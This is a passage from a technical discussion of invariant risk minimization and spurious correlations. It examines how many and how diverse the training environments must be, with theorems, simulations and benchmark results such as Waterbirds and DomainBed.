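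Three mechanisms created the spurious correlation. In the first, inserted words agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words. The third selected texts in which an existing feature agreed with the label, without inserting any words. Each correlation was reversed at test time. IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. The largest gap was on film descriptions with inserted words, where accuracy was 14.7% with ERM and 72.8% with IRM.

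Two environments suit the design because a single parameter controls the correlation in each experiment, and the environments differ in its value. The simplest case has one spurious dimension, so d_s + 1 is two. On the news articles, which have four topics, the inserted words could shift the representation in up to three directions, but their correlations with the topics still increase and decrease together.

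An experiment on short biographies comes closer to natural data. Grunenwald and colleagues paired typically male professions with typically female ones, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Pronouns, names and other words can reveal gender, so the spurious feature may be more complicated than an inserted word. On test data with the correlation reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM, but for attorneys and paralegals it rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

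A natural feature can also be harder to separate from the task. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one associated with positive reviews and the other with negative ones. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the names were misleading, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unmodified reviews.

In each of these tests, the researchers reversed the correlation they had varied in training, so the results would not reveal a second spurious feature that predicted the label equally well in both environments.

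### Counting directions across real domains

Datasets from many hospitals or cameras offer a way to count without anyone naming the spurious features first. For each domain e and label y, one can average the representations of the images. A low-rank model of these averages is

m(e, y) = m(y) + U·a(e, y)

where the r columns of U are directions shared by all domains, and a(e, y) contains r numbers for each domain and label. If r is small, differences between hundreds of domains lie in a few directions. With the exact averages, the rank of their differences within each label would give the number of directions in which the domains vary.

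The number of domains limits how many spurious directions can be found, as in the theorems. With the five hospitals in WILDS, we can find at most four directions per label, or eight for two labels, so a low count there would be weak evidence that the data contain few spurious features. With the more than 200 camera traps, we could find about 200 directions per species, if enough cameras have photographed it.

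Sampling error, by contrast, raises the count. Suppose each camera has 100 pictures of a species and the representation has 2,048 independent coordinates with variance 1. Each estimated average is then about √(2,048/100) ≈ 4.5 from the true one. The estimated averages of two cameras with identical distributions would be about 6.4 apart, and a real difference of length 1 would increase this only to about 6.5. The estimated averages would have the highest possible rank even if the cameras did not differ.

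A researcher can correct for this by shuffling the pictures of each species among the cameras and counting only directions with more variance than the shuffled data produce. This correction tends to miss weak directions, which can matter together, as with the ten weak features above.

Some differences between domains don't change a feature's relation to the label. If a camera gives all its pictures a green tint, the tint shifts the average of every species by about the same vector. This raises the count but doesn't help distinguish species within that camera's pictures. The tint can still become a spurious feature in the pooled data if some species appear mostly at that camera. For two labels, half the difference m(e, 1) − m(e, −1) corresponds to μ_e in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and the relevant rank is that of the changes in this difference between domains.

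## Does a small measured dimension mean that few environments are enough?

Suppose someone counts the directions across real domains in this way and finds three. In the linear model with equal variances, r = 3 implies that four environments can be enough. This holds only if the count reflects the data and not just the number of environments used to obtain it, the four environments vary all three directions, and deployment doesn't shift any others.

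### Low counts from few environments

A class's averages across E environments can differ in at most E − 1 directions, so two environments give at most one direction, however many spurious dimensions the data contain.

One version of the reply is therefore circular. A researcher with two environments measures r = 1 and concludes that r + 1 = 2 environments are enough, but with three environments would measure r = 2 and conclude that three are enough. Until E exceeds d_s + 1, the conclusion matches the number of environments available. ISR-Mean's count of one direction in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI is limited in the same way.

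A count far below the ceiling is more informative. If 200 cameras yield five directions, the ceiling of 199 did not limit the count. One check is to leave out each environment in turn and see whether its class average lies on the flat surface through the others. If the averages span r dimensions and E is larger than r + 1, at most r environments can lie off that surface, because each one that does needs its own dimension. With two environments, both always lie off it. With 200 cameras and five directions, at most five do, or 2.5%. If the cameras are a random sample of those the classifier will be used with, a new camera should add a direction in at most about 2.5% of cases.

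This is probably the best answer to the circularity objection, but it requires many more environments than the reply was meant to require. It also fails if the deployment environments differ from the sampled ones, for instance if all 200 cameras are in the same park.

### What covariances add

Covariance matrices don't have this limit, since the difference between two of them can have any rank up to d. But Wang and colleagues warn that when two environments have similar spurious variances, sampling noise can hide the difference between zero and nonzero eigenvalues. They address this by repeating the comparison for many pairs of environments and combining the resulting subspaces, which isn't possible with only two environments because they form a single pair.

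The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, so the two estimated covariance matrices have ranks of at most 1,056 and 55. Their difference can have a rank of up to 1,111 even if the true matrices are identical. The means of the same two environments can differ along only one dimension, and sample size or design could explain either count.

A covariance method also removes core directions whose spread changes between environments. If one hospital has blurrier scans, a core feature may vary more there among patients with the same diagnosis, and the method would treat it as spurious. The guarantees for ISR-Cov and iterative feature matching assume that the core covariance is the same in every environment.

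Where the assumptions hold, even a few environments can help a lot. Chen and colleagues simulated data with three core dimensions, 32 spurious dimensions and random spurious covariance matrices, then trained on 3 to 15 environments with 1,000 examples each. Methods that match the distribution of features across environments needed far fewer environments than ERM and IRM. The result was similar when they added a row of noise to handwritten digits. For a given digit, the noise had the same mean in every training environment, and only its covariance changed.

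In these experiments, a few environments were enough even though the spurious dimension was large. The reply could therefore be right about the number of environments for a reason unrelated to a small r. However, the logarithmic guarantee covers only linear data. For the digits, the researchers trained the matching and the classifier together because they expected matching alone to lose label information.

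### Frozen and retrained networks

Whether r can replace d_s depends on which part of the network the learner changes. If the representation is frozen, the last layer can use a spurious feature only to the extent that h(x) contains it, so a watermark that leaves h(x) unchanged can't affect the score. In that case we only need to count the directions in which h(x) can shift. That number is r, if r includes every shift that deployment can cause.

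Even so, r can be larger than the number of spurious properties, because networks are nonlinear. Suppose one property, brightness s, enters the representation of every waterbird as (s, s²). The representations in two environments with brightness 0 and 1 differ by (1, 1), and a last layer with weights (1, −1) gives the same score in both. At brightness 2 the representation is (2, 4), and the score drops by 2. Brightness alone produces two directions, so it takes three environments to keep the last layer from using it.

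A count of spurious directions measured on an ERM network may no longer apply if the learner retrains the whole network under an invariance penalty. Suppose the ERM network encodes how green the background is but doesn't encode a watermark. Greenness matches the label 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, while the watermark matches it 75% of the time in both. The ERM network has one spurious direction (r = 1), and the two environments expose it. But the watermark passes the IRM condition, because a weight of log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 is best in both environments. Retraining under the penalty can therefore produce a network that encodes the watermark, which adds a spurious direction that these two environments can't reveal.

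An invariance penalty changes representations a good deal. On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the coordinates' correlation with the label varied. The median variation was 0.45 in an ERM network with highly diverse environments. In an IRM network, apparently in the same setting, it was 0.040 after five passes through the data and 0.011 after 29, while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. The penalty had evidently suppressed colour. Colour is the only spurious feature in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a network would learn others.

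The simplest answer for a defender of the reply is to leave the representation unchanged. The DomainBed experiment described earlier suggests that this sacrifices little. But Rosenfeld and colleagues trained all its networks with ERM, so the experiment does not show what an invariance penalty would have done to the features.

### Whether the environments vary the right directions

Even when there are enough environments, they may differ very little along some direction in the spurious space. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues use the smallest eigenvalue of F, the matrix whose rank gave their identifiability condition. For any unit vector u in the spurious space, uᵀFu is the sum of the squared differences between environments along u. The smallest eigenvalue is this sum for the direction along which the environments differ least. If it is zero, the environments don't differ at all along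 that direction. If it is positive but close to zero, they differ along every direction, but a learner needs a great deal of data to detect the smallest differences.

The example with two spurious latents shows why the rank isn't enough. The first two environments have means (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the table compares three possible positions for the third. The separation γ is the largest difference between two environments in any single coordinate.

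| Mean of the third environment | Separation γ | Rank of F | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| (2, −0.9) | 2 | 2 | 0.003 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three choices have the same separation, and the first two also have the same rank. But the error in estimating the core subspace scales with the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, so the second choice needs roughly 400 times as many examples as the first. A researcher who checked only that there were three environments and that each coordinate varied strongly would miss this difference.

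A small r helps because, if every possible mean lies on an r-dimensional surface, the environments only need to vary in those r directions. The smallest of the r corresponding eigenvalues is then the one that matters. But the eigenvalues describe only the shifts between the available environments, so a direction that could shift but is the same in all of them looks identical to one that can never shift.

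### Diversity and the number of environments

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the number of environments matters less than their diversity. On standard benchmarks, they compare settings that they label low and high diversity. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 54 | 76 | 22 |
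| Colored MNIST | IRM | 61 | 84 | 23 |
| CelebA | ERM | 76 | 89 | 13 |
| CelebA | IRM | 82 | 90 | 8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 85 | 91 | 6 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68 | 84 | 16 |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74 | 86 | 12 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 79 | 87 | 8 |

For CelebA and Waterbirds, "low diversity" instead means that the environments share a spurious bias of 0.9, and "high diversity" means that the shared bias is 0. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the formal γ. Weakening the bias makes the spurious feature less useful in the pooled data, which helps any learner, including one that never compares environments.

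The gains suggest that this is mostly what happened. ERM doesn't use environment labels, so it can't benefit from comparing environments, yet it gained more than IRM and Group DRO on both datasets.

Colored MNIST has a similar problem, although the researchers set the diversity directly, as the difference between environments in how often colour disagrees with the label. A difference of 0.8 between two rates forces their average to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the two environments are the same size, colour is therefore nearly useless for predicting the label in the pooled data. ERM and IRM gained about the same amount.

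The same paper reports the median variation in correlation, measured in ERM representations, as a practical indicator of diversity. Within each dataset, the setting with the higher median had the higher worst-group accuracy. This pattern doesn't hold across datasets, since high-bias CelebA had a lower median than high-bias Waterbirds (0.18 against 0.22) but a higher worst-group accuracy with IRM (82% against 74%). The evidence for the indicator is weak, because each dataset has only two settings and bias changes along with the median.

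Simulations by Zhou and colleagues, which changed one factor at a time, give clearer evidence that diversity matters. The task was to pick out the core coordinates, which by default were four out of 20. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correct picks from 20%, the rate expected from guessing, to 100%. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. None of these simulations varied the number of environments, so only the theory supports the comparison between number and diversity.

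The simulations also contain a case where few environments are enough. The default problem had 16 spurious coordinates and only four environments, although the full-rank condition requires 17 environments. Four were enough because the features lie along known axes, so a learner can test each coordinate separately and drop it if its correlation with the label varies across environments. In the example with two spurious latents, the first two environments are enough for this test, although they were too few for IRM.

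Trained networks don't have such convenient axes. If one neuron responds to both birds and backgrounds, its correlation with the label will vary across environments, and dropping it loses information about the bird. Testing coordinates one at a time is therefore most promising for networks in which separate neurons carry the core and spurious features. It could also miss a group of neurons if each one's correlation varies too little to detect.

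### Many small shifts

A small effective dimension can also hide shifts that matter when combined. Suppose a representation has 100 spurious directions, and the spread of a class's average across environments is 4, 2 and 1 within-class standard deviations in the first three directions and 0.1 in each of the other 97.

The squared spreads add up to 16 + 4 + 1 + 0.97 = 21.97. The first three directions account for 96% of this total, and the participation ratio is 1.8, so the spurious variation is low-dimensional by either measure. But if all 97 small directions shift by 0.1, the combined shift has length 0.1 × √97 ≈ 0.98, nearly one standard deviation. A classifier that uses the right combination of these directions will be affected by the full shift.

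Whether this does harm depends on what the classifier has learned from the small directions. Suppose we have removed the three large directions and a single core feature remains, which gives 84% accuracy on its own. Suppose also that shifts in the small directions depend on the label, as in the model behind the d_s + 1 theorem, and are independent across environments with mean zero. The table shows the approximate accuracy of a linear classifier with the best weights for the pooled training data. In the worst case, the shift in a new environment points directly against the combination of small directions that the classifier uses.

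| Training environments | Accuracy in a typical new environment | Accuracy in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 51% |
| 4 | 82% | 68% |
| 20 | 84% | 78% |

With one environment, the classifier uses that environment's small shifts as if they were useful information. This lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points in a typical new environment, and in the worst case the classifier is barely better than guessing. With four environments, which would be enough if r were 3, worst-case accuracy is still 16 points below that of the core feature alone.

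The table also supports part of the reply. Excluding all 97 directions exactly would require about a hundred environments, but 20 reduce the typical loss to under one point. There is no sharp threshold because small shifts in different environments partly cancel when the classifier pools them. This cancellation assumes that the shifts average zero. If all 97 directions were weakly correlated with the same label in every training environment, pooling would not remove the correlations, and nothing in the training data would show that they were spurious.

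### A guarantee for limited new shifts

The premise that deployment shifts nothing outside the r directions is too strong to be realistic. *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, contains the strongest formal replacement for it. Their guarantee allows test environments to shift in the directions that already varied in training, within an overall limit, and also to shift somewhat in new ones. The method fits a linear predictor on a frozen representation:

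1. Compute the mean μ_e and covariance Σ_e of the representation in each training environment.
2. Multiply the representations from each environment by Σ_e^(−1/2), so that every environment has the same covariance.
3. Fit one predictor to the pooled, adjusted data, with the constraint that the mean of each environment must not affect the prediction.
4. In a new environment, where the covariance is unknown, apply the average of the training adjustments.

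In the underlying model, each environment transforms a shared set of latents ε. The target depends on β*·ε plus noise, with the same weights β* in every environment. Each environment e has its own mean b_e for the latents and its own matrix A_e, which maps them to the representation x = A_e ε. The matrices must share enough structure for a learner to recover them from the covariances.

Let β_seen be the part of β* that lies in the space spanned by the training means b_e, and let β_rest be the remainder. For linear regression, the method returns exactly β_rest. It removes the directions in which the training means vary and keeps all others, so with E environments it can remove at most E directions.

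For the worst case, an adversary picks a new environment under three restrictions. Its mean has length at most ρ. The error in the covariance adjustment can't mix the seen and unseen directions by more than a factor B. And in the unseen directions, the error has to be small enough that the true weights still beat a prediction of zero. The largest possible excess risk (the expected squared error relative to the true β*·ε) is then

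(1 + ρ²)(‖β*‖² + 2B‖β_rest‖‖β_seen‖)

The theorem also states that no linear predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

The guaranteed risk is no lower than the worst-case risk of a predictor that always outputs zero. When B = 0, the formula gives (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖², and always predicting zero has the same worst-case risk because the third restriction lets the adversary come arbitrarily close to making β_rest useless. When B > 0, the stated risk is higher than that, so the claim of optimality seems to require B = 0.

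A tighter restriction on new shifts gives a more useful bound. Suppose B = 0 and the adjustment error changes β_rest by at most a fraction δ of its length. The same calculation then limits the excess risk to

(1 + ρ²)(‖β_seen‖² + δ²‖β_rest‖²)

If β_seen accounts for 20% of ‖β*‖² and δ is 0.25, this is a quarter of the risk of always predicting zero. The loss in new directions grows gradually with the size of the shift, so the reply can hold even if new shifts occur, provided they are small in the directions the predictor uses. A defender of the reply still has to show this for a particular application. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their restriction on new variation a "no-free-lunch necessity", since a predictor can't learn to handle a kind of variation that its training data don't contain.

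Their second theorem concerns the number of environments. It assumes that the means b_e are random with covariance Σ_b and vary only outside a core subspace. Once E reaches the rank of Σ_b, the method finds the best worst-case predictor almost surely. This takes one environment fewer than the usual d_s + 1, because the constraint uses the means themselves and not just the differences between them. With fewer environments, the theorem bounds the additional risk by a multiple of

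(‖Σ_b‖/ξ) · √(r_eff/E)

plus a similar term for the confidence level. Here ‖Σ_b‖ is the largest eigenvalue, r_eff is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, and ξ is the smallest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. The bound applies when E is at least r_eff.

The square root could support the reply, since r_eff can be far below the rank, but it doesn't help for the 100 directions in the earlier example. Of those directions, 97 have equal variance, which makes ξ zero and the bound infinite. This is true even though r_eff is only 21.97/16 ≈ 1.4, so that the bound applies from two environments onwards.

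The expression above is large even when the variances are unequal. If 100 variances are all at least ξ apart, the largest exceeds 99ξ and their sum exceeds 4,950ξ, so the expression is at least 70 for any E below 100. The theorem multiplies it by an unspecified constant that depends on the adjustment error, so the bound might still be small if the adjustment is nearly exact. Otherwise, the bound shows how the risk falls as E grows, but not that a few environments are enough.

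Results on DomainBed datasets indicate how well a few training environments work in practice. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the test environments. All columns use the same frozen ERM features and differ only in how the last layer is fitted.

| Dataset | Training environments | ERM | IRM | Domain-adjusted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
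| PACS | 3 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 3 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 5 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

The method gains up to about three points over ERM. Fitting the last layer with data from the test environment had gained far more, so the features allowed a much better classifier than one could identify from three or five environments. Part of that gap may come from changes that aren't spurious correlations in the strict sense, such as the difference between photographs and clip art. Still, one would expect such a gap if new environments shift the representation in directions along which the training environments did not differ.

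The constraint can also remove core features. If one environment has more waterbirds than another, their overall means differ partly along the direction that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Requiring the means to have no effect then partly suppresses that direction, much as LEACE did on Waterbirds. A researcher can avoid this by giving every environment the same share of each label.

### Samples per environment

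The results so far mostly assume unlimited data from each environment. Zhou and colleagues estimate how much data a learner needs when the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least proportional to γ². With k core dimensions out of d, the critical number of examples per environment is

n* = constant × k(d − k)/(Eγ²)

Below half this number, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the core subspace. Above twice this number, some method has an average squared error proportional to k(d − k)/(nEγ²), where k(d − k) is the number of free parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space.

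Multiplying n* by E gives the total sample size, and E cancels. Doubling the number of environments at the same separation halves the data needed from each but leaves the total unchanged. Doubling the separation cuts the total to a quarter. As γ approaches zero, the required sample size grows without limit, and when the environments don't differ, no amount of data identifies the core features.

A small dimension helps here. For a representation with 2,048 dimensions and ten core dimensions, k(d − k) is 20,380. If a researcher could first reduce the representation to the ten core and three spurious dimensions, k(d − k) would be 30, which would lower the required sample size by a factor of almost 700. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so a researcher can use it to compare two designs but not to calculate how many images Waterbirds would need. The reduction helps only if it keeps the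 core features and any small spurious directions that the deployed network will still use.

### Computation

Even a single spurious coordinate, two environments and enough data may not make the problem tractable. Zhou and colleagues construct a problem with many ordinary coordinates Z and one spurious coordinate

W = μ_e Y + noise

where μ_e differs between the two environments. The label Y depends on Z only through one hidden direction, which involves few of the coordinates. An exhaustive search finds this direction with a polynomial number of examples but takes exponential time. Any fast method that finds it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard.

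That assumption is unproven. A conjecture about finding hidden cliques in random graphs motivates it, but Zhou and colleagues say that the assumption does not follow from existing results on that conjecture. They also point out that a closely related version of the problem can be easy when the covariance between Z and the label directly reveals the hidden direction.

The difficulty in this construction comes from searching for a hidden core direction, which would be just as hard without the spurious coordinate W. Because W's covariance with the label changes between the environments, a learner can identify it at once and drop it. The result shows that a spurious dimension of one doesn't guarantee efficient learning, but it isn't evidence that spurious features are hard to remove.

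The hard construction also seems remote from the trained networks in this literature. On Waterbirds, DFR recovered a good classifier from about 500 balanced images with logistic regression, which would be impossible if the core features were hidden in this way. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a worst case, not a claim about typical benchmarks. In their small simulations, which did not implement the hard construction, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. When the core features in a frozen representation are easy to decode, directions that do not vary across the available environments are probably a more serious obstacle than computation.
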